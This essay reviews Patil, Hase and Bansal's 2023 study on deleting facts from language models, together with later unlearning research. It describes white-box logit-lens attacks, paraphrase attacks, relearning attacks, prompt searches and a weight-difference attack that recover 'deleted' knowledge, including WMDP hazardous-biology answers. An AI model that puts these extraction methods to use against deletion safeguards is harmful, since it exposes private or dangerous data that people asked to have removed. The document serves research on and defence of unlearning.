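# How Vaidehi Patil's work on deleting information from language models was received, and how its claim has held up

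## What did Patil and her colleagues test, and what did they find?

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* (2023), by Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, is a study of whether anyone can permanently delete a single fact from a large language model (LLM). The researchers, all at UNC Chapel Hill, used the best editing methods of the time to delete facts that a model could state, then tried to recover them. In their main experiment, they recovered up to 38% of the deleted facts. Patil and Hase contributed equally to the work, which first appeared online in September 2023. The team published a revised version in 2024 as a spotlight paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

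### Why deleting a fact is hard

Some of what a language model learns from its training text is unwelcome. Patil and colleagues mention memorised personal details, knowledge that could help someone hurt people, and outdated facts. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, also gives people a right to have their personal data erased. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, machine-learning researchers often take that right to cover trained models as well as their training data, though the legal question is still open.

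A language model stores what it learns in billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together, so information can't be deleted from it like a row from a database. Bogen and colleagues say bluntly that nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information among the weights and remove it. The dependable alternative is to take the text out of the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive and would have to be repeated for the next batch of deletion requests. Even then, a model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce it, because the model has learned a good deal about phone numbers in general.

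Unlearning attempts to avoid the expense by changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Regulators do not seem to think the problem is solved. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) opened a consultation on its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary published on a law firm's blog, reads the draft as accepting that personal data cannot currently really be deleted from a trained model. The commentary objects to treating output filters as a remedy, because they only hide data that remain in the weights. It contrasts this with a search engine, which can remove a result at a person's request in a way that the person can check.

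The objection turns on the difference between suppression and removal. Suppressed knowledge is still in the model, which no longer states it. Removed knowledge cannot be recovered from the model at all. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods for language models, gives two reasons why so many methods aim only at suppression: true removal often means modifying all of a model's weights, which is costly and may make the model worse at everything else, and complete erasure is hard to guarantee anyway. (Bogen and colleagues use the words a little differently. For them "removal" concerns the influence of training data, and they class model editing, the technique that Patil and colleagues tested, as a form of suppression from the start.)

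### Model editing and the logit lens

Model editing alters a small part of a trained model's weights to change specific facts or behaviours. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which rewrites one weight matrix in one layer, treating the matrix as a lookup table from subjects to their properties. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can alter thousands of facts at once.

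Both methods were built to correct or update facts. Patil and her colleagues used them to delete facts because they were unhappy with the usual approach of training a model with human or AI feedback until it declined to answer. They thought it was poor safety to leave a model able to describe how to make a bioweapon and rely on it to refuse, and clever prompts kept getting past the refusals. In principle, editing the weights to delete a fact should prevent anyone from recovering it, whether through a future prompt or by downloading the weights and inspecting them.

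A language model processes a prompt layer by layer, and at each layer it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer adjusts. After the last layer, the model uses a matrix to convert the hidden state into a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary to come next. The logit lens is a technique that applies this final step to the hidden state from an earlier layer, which produces a ranked list of likely next tokens at that layer. In the first layers the list is often nonsense, but in later layers it tends to move towards the answer that the model will eventually give.

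Editing methods at the time targeted a model's final output. Patil and her colleagues suspected that an edit could remove a fact from that output but leave it in the middle layers.

### What counts as getting a fact back

In their set-up, an attacker wants the answer A to a question Q. The attacker runs some procedure on the model to get a list of candidate answers, and the attack succeeds if A is anywhere on the list. The length of the list is the attack budget, B.

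Earlier work on extraction had generally allowed the attacker one guess, which Patil and her colleagues thought was too strict a standard for success. They had three kinds of attacker in mind. The first does not know the answer but can check guesses, as a thief can try several passwords on an account. The second can act on every guess without knowing which is right, which they call "parallel pursuit". For example, someone who wants to harass a person by email can write to all ten possible addresses. The third is the data's owner or a regulator, who already knows the answer and wants to be sure that others cannot find it. A woman who has asked a company to delete her work address from a model would probably not be satisfied if a simple procedure could reliably produce a short list that included her address.

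These arguments are strongest for information like phone numbers, which nobody would get right in twenty blind guesses, and weaker for the name of a country.

The score is the share of facts for which the attack succeeds:

AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ]

N is the number of deleted facts, yᵢ is the true answer to the i-th question, and Cᵢ is the candidate list for that question. 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ] equals 1 if the answer is on the list and 0 if it isn't. So if an attacker tries to recover 587 deleted facts and 221 of the candidate lists contain the right answer, the score is 221/587, or about 38%.

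A deletion method could get a perfect score of zero by ruining the model, so the researchers also measured how much an edit reduced accuracy on other facts. They tested 100 facts drawn at random from the same dataset, and "neighbours", questions with the same relation and the same answer as the deleted fact. Someone who deletes the location of one Spanish university would presumably want the model to still know that the others are in Spain.

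### The three attacks

Two of the attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can read its hidden states. The third is black-box, so the attacker can only send inputs and sample outputs.

The paper's running example is the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. Suppose that an engineer has edited the model so that it no longer completes "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" with "Spain". In the head-projection attack, the attacker feeds in that same sentence and applies the logit lens at several layers. In the paper's illustration, one of the earlier lists reads "Downtown", "Dublin", "Switzerland", "Spain". Later comes "Madrid", "Spain", "Catalonia", "Barcelona". At the final layer the top words are "the", "a", "Madrid" and "one", and Spain has gone. Anyone who judged the edit by the model's output would call it a success. The attacker,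 though, has been collecting the top four words from each of five layers, which gives a budget of B = 20, and "Spain" is among them. (Words that turn up at more than one layer count once, so the real list can be shorter than twenty.)

The probability-delta attack uses the same readings but looks at how they change between layers. If "Spain" enters the top of the ranking in the middle of the model and has left it by the end, its probability must rise at some point and fall at another. So the attacker subtracts each layer's probabilities from the next layer's and collects the words that changed most. After trying several variants on a separate set of 100 facts, the researchers chose to take the two words whose probability rose most at each of ten layers, again twenty candidates in all.

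The rephrasing attack doesn't require access to the inside of the model. A second language model paraphrases the original sentence, and the attacker samples several completions of each paraphrase. Four paraphrases with five samples each worked best. An editing method trains on particular wordings, and its edits carry over well, though imperfectly, to others, so an attacker who tries enough wordings may find one that the edit missed. In the paper's example, the edited model no longer gives "Spain" for the original sentence but does give it for "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of", a paraphrase that also makes the question more precise.

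### What the attackers recovered

The main experiment used GPT-J, a freely available model with six billion weights, and CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. None of the facts was sensitive. Patil and her colleagues chose them because checking whether a one-word answer is on a list is much easier than checking for, for example, a vague description of something dangerous. They kept only facts with single-token answers that GPT-J already answered correctly. This left 587 facts, which they deleted one at a time with ROME. The edit trained the model to reply with the meaningless word "dummy" instead of the answer.

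The edits were nearly perfect by the usual measure, achieving 99.6% of the possible increase in the probability of the replacement. They changed accuracy on other, randomly chosen facts by about half a percentage point. Yet with 20 candidate answers allowed (B = 20), the probability-delta attack recovered 38% of the deleted facts, the head-projection attack 37%, and rephrasing 29%. The budget of 20 does not fully explain these results, because the probability-delta attack still succeeded about 18% of the time with a single guess. Success rates levelled off beyond 20 candidates.

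MEMIT did worse. With the same "dummy" objective, the head-projection attack recovered 67% of the CounterFact facts and 89% of those in zsRE, a second dataset of short questions and answers. The 89% is the highest figure the authors stress. MEMIT may have done worse because spreading an edit over several layers leaves more for an attacker to find. But its edits also took hold less firmly and did less damage to neighbouring facts, so the authors allow that the gap may only reflect how strongly each method changed the model.

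In an appendix, the researchers repeat the ROME experiment on the seven-billion-weight version of Llama-2, a newer model from Meta. The white-box attacks recovered 62% and 63% of the facts, and rephrasing recovered 56%. These figures need caution because ROME worked less well on Llama-2 than on GPT-J. The edits achieved only about 75% of the possible change, and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 15 points. Some of the "deleted" facts were perhaps never properly suppressed. A different objective, which trains the edit to lower the probability of the true answer directly, avoids this problem. With it, that probability fell by 98.5% on the original wording, but rephrasing still recovered 51% of the facts.

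### Defences that worked, up to a point

Traces of a deleted fact can survive in a model's hidden states, so Patil and her colleagues tested two defences meant to delete it there too. The head-projection defence adds a penalty whenever the answer ranks among the top words at any of a chosen set of layers. The Max-Entropy defence flattens the whole ranking at each of those layers so that no word stands out. They also tried a third defence, against rephrased questions, which includes paraphrases of the question in the edit itself.

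The table gives their results for GPT-J edited with ROME on CounterFact, with B = 20. The first three rows are for ordinary editing objectives, and the last column shows the loss of accuracy on neighbouring facts.

| Objective of the edit | Head projection | Probability delta | Rephrasing | Neighbour loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 |
| Make the true answer unlikely | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 |
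| State a false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 |
| Head-projection defence | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 6.4 |
| Max-Entropy defence | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 |
| Rephrasing defence | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% | 6.2 |

The third row shows that teaching a model to state a falsehood, a common way of testing editing methods, left the true answer readable in its hidden states nearly every time.

Max-Entropy is clearly the best of the white-box defences, and Patil and her colleagues emphasise the fall from 38% to 2.4%. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. Compared with the better of the ordinary objectives, the one that makes the true answer unlikely, the fall is from 25% to 2.4%, which is still large. The defence was less effective in some other tests. With MEMIT on the same facts, the probability-delta attack still recovered 39%. On GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, the attack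 recovered 41% of the facts deleted by ROME with the Max-Entropy defence, against 34% with the plain "dummy" edit.

The rephrasing defence failed unless the attacker used exactly the paraphrases that had gone into the edit. More aggressive edits made the attack less successful, but they also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by almost 28 points.

Of the 587 facts, the stronger white-box attack recovers about 221 after the ordinary "dummy" edit and about 14 with the Max-Entropy defence. An auditor who ran only this test on the defended models would report that 573 facts were gone. But someone with no access to the weights can still recover about 164 facts from those models by rephrasing the questions, compared with about 170 from the undefended ones. Even if those 164 include all 14 that the white-box attack recovered, at least 150 facts pass the white-box test as deleted and come back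 under rephrasing. Rephrasing can also miss facts that white-box attacks recover. After the edit that inserts a false answer, rephrasing recovers a fifth of the facts, while the white-box attacks recover almost all of them. A fact that one test fails to find may therefore be suppressed rather than removed, and it takes a different test to find out.

### What the authors concluded

Patil and colleagues called deletion "a tractable but difficult problem". The evidence that it is tractable comes mainly from the Max-Entropy results for GPT-J, and the evidence that it is difficult is that no defence they tried withstood all three attacks. They considered model editing the most promising approach, ahead of changing the data used in training or fine-tuning. They also argued that even a low rate of recovery is serious when the recovered fact is somebody's private information.

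The 2023 preprint was more pessimistic in places than the conference version. In the preprint, Patil and colleagues wrote that deletion might resemble other security problems, in which defenders are "always playing catch-up" with new attacks, but they dropped this remark from the conference version. They also changed their summary of how the defences performed against attacks they had not been designed for. In the preprint's introduction, they wrote that the defences "fare worse" on such attacks and gave rephrasing as an example. In the conference version, they wrote that the defences "fare well" on a second white-box attack. The main table of results is the same in both versions, and each description fits some of the results. In the ethics statement of both versions, they warned that the problem of sensitive information in language models may be "fundamentally difficult to solve".

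## Who took the paper up, and what did they use it for?

Patil and her colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 2024 in Vienna as a spotlight, a tier between posters and orals. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2024 Statistics*, 367 of 7,304 submissions (5%) became spotlights and another 86 became orals. That places the paper in roughly the top fifth of the 2,260 that ICLR accepted that year. Conference reviewers don't normally rerun experiments, though, so the spotlight doesn't show that the results replicate.

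On their conference slides, Patil and colleagues give the 38% result with a budget of 10 candidates, but in the paper the budget is 20. The paper's figure is probably correct, since the appendix describes how they tuned the attacks for a budget of 20.

Journalists were more interested in ChatGPT, which Patil and her colleagues had not tested. In Tech.co's *Why Deleting Your Sensitive Data From ChatGPT May Be Extremely Hard*, Aaron Drapkin correctly reported the success rates for GPT-J. He reasoned that because the model behind the free version of ChatGPT was about 28 times larger, deleting data from it should in theory be harder. He was guessing, and later work by Patil suggests the opposite. ChatGPT's users can't read its hidden states, so an outsider could only have tried the rephrasing attack. Patil and her colleagues noted that OpenAI's public interface allowed the kind of sampling this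 attack needs.

Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, also ran a story on the paper. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues link to the story in their slides on OpenUnlearning, a project to unify unlearning research. The link appears on the slide about why models should unlearn information.

### From editing to unlearning

The 2023 experiments were about model editing, but much of their later use has been in research on unlearning. In the paper, Patil and her colleagues distinguished their work from unlearning methods, which they said generally tried to remove the influence of particular training examples. They wrote that this might be the wrong approach to a fact that a model gives in reply to harmless questions. On their conference poster, however, they advertised "a threat model for LLM unlearning" and defined unlearning broadly, as removing information from a model. Under that definition,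 the 38% is a reason for caution about any claim that a model has been made to forget something. Two evaluations of unlearning from 2024, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues and by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, cite the paper as evidence that a model can keep knowledge it no longer states.

This goes slightly beyond what the experiments can show. *SoK* sorts unlearning methods by whether they aim at removal or only at suppression. Suppression includes training a model to decline, to give a wrong answer, or to assign a lower probability to the right answer. These methods closely resemble the three ordinary objectives that Patil and her colleagues used for their edits, so it is perhaps unsurprising that the edits often only suppressed the facts. The methods that *SoK* lists as attempts at removal are mostly variants of gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted text so that the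 model gets worse at predicting it.

In an appendix, Patil and her colleagues tested a method close to gradient ascent, though they did not call it that. They fine-tuned a single weight matrix of GPT-J to make the true answer less likely. The probability-delta attack still recovered 93% of the facts, head projection 48% and rephrasing 29%. The fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27 points. The worry about unlearning therefore had some direct support in 2023, although it came from one matrix in one model.

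### The same attacks on models that read images

Patil and five co-authors reused the attack-and-defence framework in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), which applies it to models that take images as well as text. An attacker can prompt such a model with an image, a question or both, so there are more ways to extract a deleted fact.

The team built a benchmark called UnLOK-VQA by extending an existing set of questions about images. For each fact, an automated pipeline generated more samples, similar to the original to varying degrees, and people filtered out the poor ones. Researchers can use the samples to check whether a deletion still holds when the same fact is asked for in other ways, and whether it damages knowledge the model should keep.

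The researchers ran four white-box and three black-box attacks against six deletion objectives. Attacks that combined image and text succeeded 45.5% of the time, compared with 39% for text alone and 32% for images alone. The best defence again deleted the answer from the model's hidden states, reducing the combined attack's success rate to 15.7%. That is much worse than the 2.4% that the Max-Entropy defence achieved against one attack in 2023, but the models, questions and attacks differ, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

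Patil and her co-authors also found that larger models resisted the attacks better, and suggested that scaling up could make models safer. Drapkin had guessed the opposite about ChatGPT.

The 2023 results are less consistent. With edits that make the true answer unlikely, head projection recovered 36% of the facts from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights), 22% from GPT-J (6 billion) and 16% from Llama-2 (7 billion). Rephrasing recovered more from the larger models, with rates of 6%, 23% and 51% respectively. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J and Llama-2 are nearly the same size and the edits did more collateral damage to Llama-2. Still, whether larger models are safer may depend on the attack, and all three models are far smaller than the one behind ChatGPT.

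Patil has continued to work on deleting information from models. Patil's 2025 CV lists UPCORE, a paper with Elias Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal that was then under review for ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. The full title describes it as "utility-preserving coreset design" for unlearning. A coreset is a well-chosen subset of a larger dataset, and UPCORE aims to balance forgetting against keeping the model useful. Patil was also the lead organiser of an ICML 2025 workshop on machine unlearning for generative AI.

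### Does the attacker need to know the original prompt?

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) criticises the 2023 white-box attacks for the "relatively strong assumption" that the attacker has the original prompt. The attacks do assume this, since the attacker feeds in the exact sentence the engineer used for the edit, which a thief would not usually know. The assumption is more reasonable for a regulator or for the person whose data the company deleted, because they know what they asked the company to remove, and the company could tell them which sentence it used.

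The rephrasing attack never submits the original sentence, which seems to make it a better reply, but it relies on paraphrases that an attacker who did not know the answer could not have made. Patil and her colleagues gave the paraphrasing model the complete statement, including the answer, kept only the paraphrases that ended with the answer, and then cut off that last word.

Including the answer in the attack may also have helped the edited model. In the Madrid example, the successful paraphrase ends "is located in the country of", a natural phrase to write after reading "Spain", and one that prompts the edited model to name a country. An attacker who wanted to know the country could add those words without seeing the answer, so the effect may be small. Patil and her colleagues do not report a version of the attack without the answer, which would settle the question.

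Sun and colleagues propose an attack that does not require the original prompt. It exploits the form of the edit itself. When ROME changes a single fact, it adds this to one of the model's weight matrices:

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here k is the hidden state that represents the subject of the fact ("Autonomous University of Madrid"), r is the correction to what the matrix returns for that subject, and C is a table of statistics that researchers typically estimate from Wikipedia text. The denominator is just a number. Multiplying the change by C gives

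ΔW C = r kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

and every row of the result is a multiple of k. The edit therefore carries a fingerprint of its subject. The attacker compares the fingerprint with the hidden states of many candidate subjects and picks the closest match. To find the prompt, the attacker looks for the candidate wording on which the edited model has become much more certain than the original model was. The last step is to ask the original model for the answer. On an eight-billion-weight Llama-3 model, Sun and colleagues identified more than 99% of the edited subjects, and the prompts they recovered had a semantic similarity of 88% to the real ones.

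This attack makes strong assumptions. The attacker needs the model's weights from before and after the edit, must know the editing method, and must start with lists of candidates that include the right subject and the right prompt. Anyone with the original weights already has the deleted fact and only needs to find out which fact it was. That is a realistic danger when a developer publishes a model and later an edited version. Patil and her colleagues considered an attacker who knows what to ask but has only the edited model, so I would not treat either paper as refuting the other.

 

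### Public facts and lucky guesses

The researchers who built REVS, a later editing method, object that Patil and her colleagues tested deletion only on public facts, not private data. Patil's team chose public facts because one-word answers are easy to check. That is a good reason to start with them, but it doesn't show that the results carry over to private data such as phone numbers.

The 38% rate may be too high for phone numbers. A well-known fact appears in the training text many times and in many wordings, so a model may store it in more places than a phone number it saw twice. A phone number also runs to several tokens, which an attacker would have to read out of the hidden states one after another. Patil and her colleagues thought the logit lens could do this, but they did not try it. The best reply to this objection is probably that a company promising to delete someone's number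 needs evidence that its method works, and the method's record on easier-to-check facts is not encouraging.

Another problem with the test is that twenty candidates will sometimes include the right answer by chance, even if the model has lost the fact completely. Seven guesses cover every continent, and a list of twenty prominent countries would answer many questions about where things are. Patil and her colleagues report no chance rate in the main text or the appendices.

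Suppose that a list of twenty would contain the answer by luck in a share c of cases, and that the attack succeeds in a share a. If luck is equally likely for every fact that the model has really lost, the share of facts still in the model is

r = (a − c) / (1 − c)

If the attack's measured success rate is 38%, it would really have recovered 31% of the facts at a chance rate of 10%, or 17% at a chance rate of 25%. These chance rates are only illustrations, since nobody can work out the true one from the published tables.

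An engineer who deletes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid still wants the model to keep the fact that Madrid is in Spain. Even without luck, "Spain" could then appear in the hidden states just because the university has "Madrid" in its name, no matter how well the edit worked.

A rough check would be to run the same attacks on facts the model never knew, such as the one-token CounterFact questions that GPT-J failed to answer, about two thirds of the total. The share of those questions where the list still included the right answer would give a baseline. That baseline might be low, because the questions the model missed were presumably harder to guess.

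Some of the published results limit how much guesswork can explain. The probability-delta attack recovered 18% of the facts with a single guess, where luck should matter much less. With the full budget of 20 guesses, its success on the same facts ranged from 2.4% to 99.8% depending on the objective of the edit, and luck can't explain the 99.8%. The 2.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Max-Entropy defence flattens the rankings and may just fill the attacker's list with junk. Guesswork and related knowledge could account for a fair part of the 38%, but very probably not all of it.

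## Do later tests find that unlearned knowledge is still there?

Researchers have mostly found that unlearned knowledge is still there, though how much they find depends on the method. Their studies also test a broader claim than Patil and her colleagues made. In their 2023 work, Patil and her colleagues edited single facts and did not train the edited models further to see whether the facts came back. Later researchers tested models that had unlearned larger bodies of material, such as the Harry Potter books or hazardous biology. They looked for what was left by reading hidden states, training the models a little more, and changing the prompts.

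### Reading hidden states

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (February 2024) cites Patil's paper as a precedent for searching hidden states. Lynch, Guo and colleagues searched those of "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter universe, using text in which generic words replaced the books' names and terms. Eldan and Russinovich had measured the model's "familiarity", GPT-4's grade for how well a model continues Harry Potter passages, and found it 77% lower than the original model's.

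Lynch and colleagues suspected that this score overstated how well the method worked. To get a high grade, the model had to use words from the books, which the training had taught it to avoid. So they asked trivia questions instead. On questions with two options, the unlearned model did nearly as well as the original, and on short-answer questions it did slightly better. They then trained probes to find the right answer from the hidden states. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate for the unlearned model as for the original.

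The probes are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they seem, because this model would answer the trivia questions without them. It had lost a way of writing about Harry Potter more than it had lost the facts. A better test would use a model that also fails the trivia questions.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied RMU, a 2024 unlearning method that trains a model to push its hidden states towards a random vector whenever a chosen topic comes up. They tested a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,273 four-option questions about hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark, where guessing scores 25%. RMU cut the model's accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%.

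They compared RMU with NPO, which trains a model away from unwanted answers, and with DPO, which they used as ordinary safety training to make the model prefer refusing. The table gives percentage accuracy on the biology questions.

| Method | After the method | Logit lens, best layer | After training on 10 retain-set examples | With a direction removed from the hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
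| RMU | 29.9 | 31.8 | 61.6 | 64.7 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 48.2 | 57.0 | 50.7 |

The logit lens, which had worked well on edited facts, recovered almost nothing from the RMU model. The original model's accuracy was 39.4 points above chance. After RMU it was 4.9 points above chance, and the logit lens raised that only to 6.8. Training the RMU model on ten examples from the retain set, the material that the model is supposed to keep, brought accuracy back to 61.6%, which is 36.6 points above chance.

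The two logit-lens tests define success differently. Patil's attackers succeeded if the answer was anywhere among twenty candidates, while Łucki and colleagues took the single most likely letter out of A, B, C and D. RMU is also a poor target for any tool that reads hidden states, because it scrambles them. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured the perplexity of an eight-billion-weight Llama model, or how badly it predicts text, after RMU. Perplexity rose by a factor of about 10,000 on the forget topics and didn't change on general text. A model that had never been trained on those topics would presumably not do so badly.

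Deeb and Roger (2024) conclude in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that a probe may find information in a model's hidden states but isn't powerful enough to detect everything in its weights. The last column of the table supports this. Łucki and colleagues compared hidden states before and after unlearning, found a direction at each layer that separated the two, and subtracted it as the model ran. They changed no weights, so the 64.7% must come from knowledge that RMU had left in place. NPO held up better, which they take as a sign of deeper unlearning, but it also damaged the model's general knowledge more.

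More recently, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained probes to tell whether a text belonged to the forget set. The probes could still do this after every major unlearning method they tried, even on texts held out from the probes' training. However, detecting that a text was in the forget set does not show that its content can be recovered, and the probes might be picking up traces left by unlearning itself. Goel and colleagues partly address this by counting only the information that the hidden states of the original and unlearned models share. They find that models with more of this shared information are more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data.

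### Training the model a little more

Relearning tests have an obvious weakness, because training a model on Harry Potter may simply teach it the material again. Lynch and colleagues trained the "Who's Harry Potter" model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the text, and its familiarity score rose close to that of the original Llama-2. Some of that rise probably came from new learning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to unlearning tests more generally.

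*Open-MMUnlearning*, a benchmark from 2026, tests for leftover knowledge by comparing how fast two models learn the deleted material. It gives the same amount of training to the unlearned model and to a model that only ever saw the retain set. If the unlearned model is consistently faster, some of the knowledge was probably still there. A high score after unlimited training would not show this, since any model can learn the material eventually.

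The other way to respond to this objection is to train on text that doesn't contain the answers. Łucki and colleagues did this with their ten examples. The model then answered about 400 more specialised questions correctly, and ten examples could hardly have taught it that many answers.

Deeb and Roger built a whole test on this principle. They first define removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

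I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells you about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably any different.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimate it. They take facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn them all. Then they split the facts into a large group, T, and a small group, V, retrain the model on T, and test it on V. The facts in T don't reveal those in V, so if the facts in V come back, they must have survived in the weights. Retraining can bring them back because unlearning may train a model to suppress such facts in general, and undoing this for T also undoes it for V.

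They tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers, mainly on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each group V had 157 questions and each T had 628. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for facts that the model had learned in its original training. The ratio isn't adjusted for guessing. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% would mean that about 80% of its accuracy above chance had returned.

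The exception was a dataset of random names and birthdays that Deeb and Roger made up, fine-tuned the model on, and then tried to unlearn. RMU again failed, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%, compared with at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining on T for a model that had never seen the birthdays. So these two methods may have removed most of the birthdays, and an unlearning method can evidently pass the retraining test. Deeb and Roger suspect that what a model learns in brief fine-tuning is shallower and easier to undo than what it learned in its original training. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will overstate how well unlearning works.

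A low score in this test is weaker evidence than a high one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might leave V hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to create a similar case by training a model to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving others'. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. This is some reassurance that the test can detect hidden facts, although the hiding was artificial.

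The result has since held up on a newer model. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran the test on Llama-3.1-8B. RMU cut accuracy on dates of events from 68.4% to 33.0%, and retraining raised it to 64.3%. On hazardous biology, RMU cut accuracy from 64.0% to 26.7%, and retraining raised it only to 49.8%. Some of the remaining loss in biology may reflect general damage to the model, because in that run RMU also lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge from 65.1% to 45.5%, a much larger drop than Deeb and Roger had allowed in their main results.

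Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning mostly changes the few directions in which hidden states vary most. Many different texts share those directions, so retraining on some of the texts undoes the change for all of them. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that whether harmless training data revives lost knowledge depends more on the form of its sentences than on its topic. Researchers had tended to assume that the topic mattered more. The team used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and made a model unlearn ten of them. They then tried to revive those authors' full names by training the model either on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or on questions about different authors' full names. The second approach worked better with all three unlearning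 methods they tried. With gradient ascent, at one stage of unlearning, the questions about the same authors revived none of the names, even though the questions contained them, while the questions about different authors' full names revived them quickly.

Data containing the answers worked less well than data without them, so it is less likely that the test itself taught the model the answers. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, another 2026 study, found a similar result at the level of individual weights. When training on unrelated material brought back an erased concept, the weights moved almost directly back along the path they had taken during erasure.

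### Changing the prompt

Prompting is the only one of these routes open to outsiders when a company offers a model only through a website, and it recovers the least. Lynch and colleagues found that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's training) and short summaries of the books modestly increased the model's familiarity with the books.

Doshi and Cooper Stickland ran a fuller black-box evaluation in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (November 2024). They tested RMU and a gradient-ascent method on two models and three sets of questions. They reworded the questions, translated them, or put unrelated solved examples before them, and reported accuracy increases of up to 1,750%. The largest increase was from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing. The unlearned models often gave no usable answer, so their scores started far below chance. Even with the best prompt for each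 model, all twelve scores stayed below 40%, and five were below 25%. The original models had scored between 42% and 71%.

The models' accuracy on the questions they did answer is a better sign that knowledge survived. The model that scored 1.0% was right on 51% of the questions it did answer, compared with 47% for the original model, though it may have answered only the easy ones. But Doshi and Cooper Stickland also trained the unlearned models on ordinary web text, and almost all the lost accuracy returned, so the weak results from prompting don't mean that the knowledge was gone.

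Łucki and colleagues used an automated search to find a stronger prompt, a prefix that raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9% without changing its weights, though the search needed white-box access. Indirect questions may also get around unlearning. Instead of asking which country a university is in, someone could ask what currency its students use. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark published in 2026, tested five unlearning methods, including RMU, using recovery methods that add no new knowledge. These usually recovered more answers to questions that chain several facts together than to direct ones.

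### How a model can keep an answer and not state it

Most of these figures come from multiple-choice tests. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found that such tests often overstate the success of unlearning. A model might fail to pick the right letter but still retain enough information to write out the answer. With this in mind, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, returned to examining hidden states and gave a mathematical argument for why output is a poor guide to what a model has lost.

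The argument concerns the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into a score for every word. Only the differences between scores affect the words' probabilities. If three words score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and adding 5 to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Suppose a model stores an answer along a direction in its final hidden state, and moving along that direction raises every word's score equally. The answer is then in the hidden state but has no effect on the output.

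Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this into two bounds, where S is the sensitive answer, R is the final hidden state, C is the text so far, and Z is the next word.

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Here μ_S is the average position of the hidden state along the chosen direction for a given answer, N(μ_S) and Var(μ_S) measure how much that position varies between answers, and τ² is the noise in the same direction. The quantity ε measures how unequally a step in that direction changes the scores. It depends only on the final matrix, and when it is zero the output contains no information about S. But ε does not appear in the first bound, so the hidden state can still contain plenty. The theorem shows only that such a model is possible, so the team used probes to test whether unlearning produces similar models.

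Their probe is a trained version of the logit lens. At each layer, they start with a copy of the model's final step and train it to write out the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. A probe this large could memorise the answers during training instead of reading them from the model, so they trained it on 80% of the forget-set questions and scored it on the other 20%.

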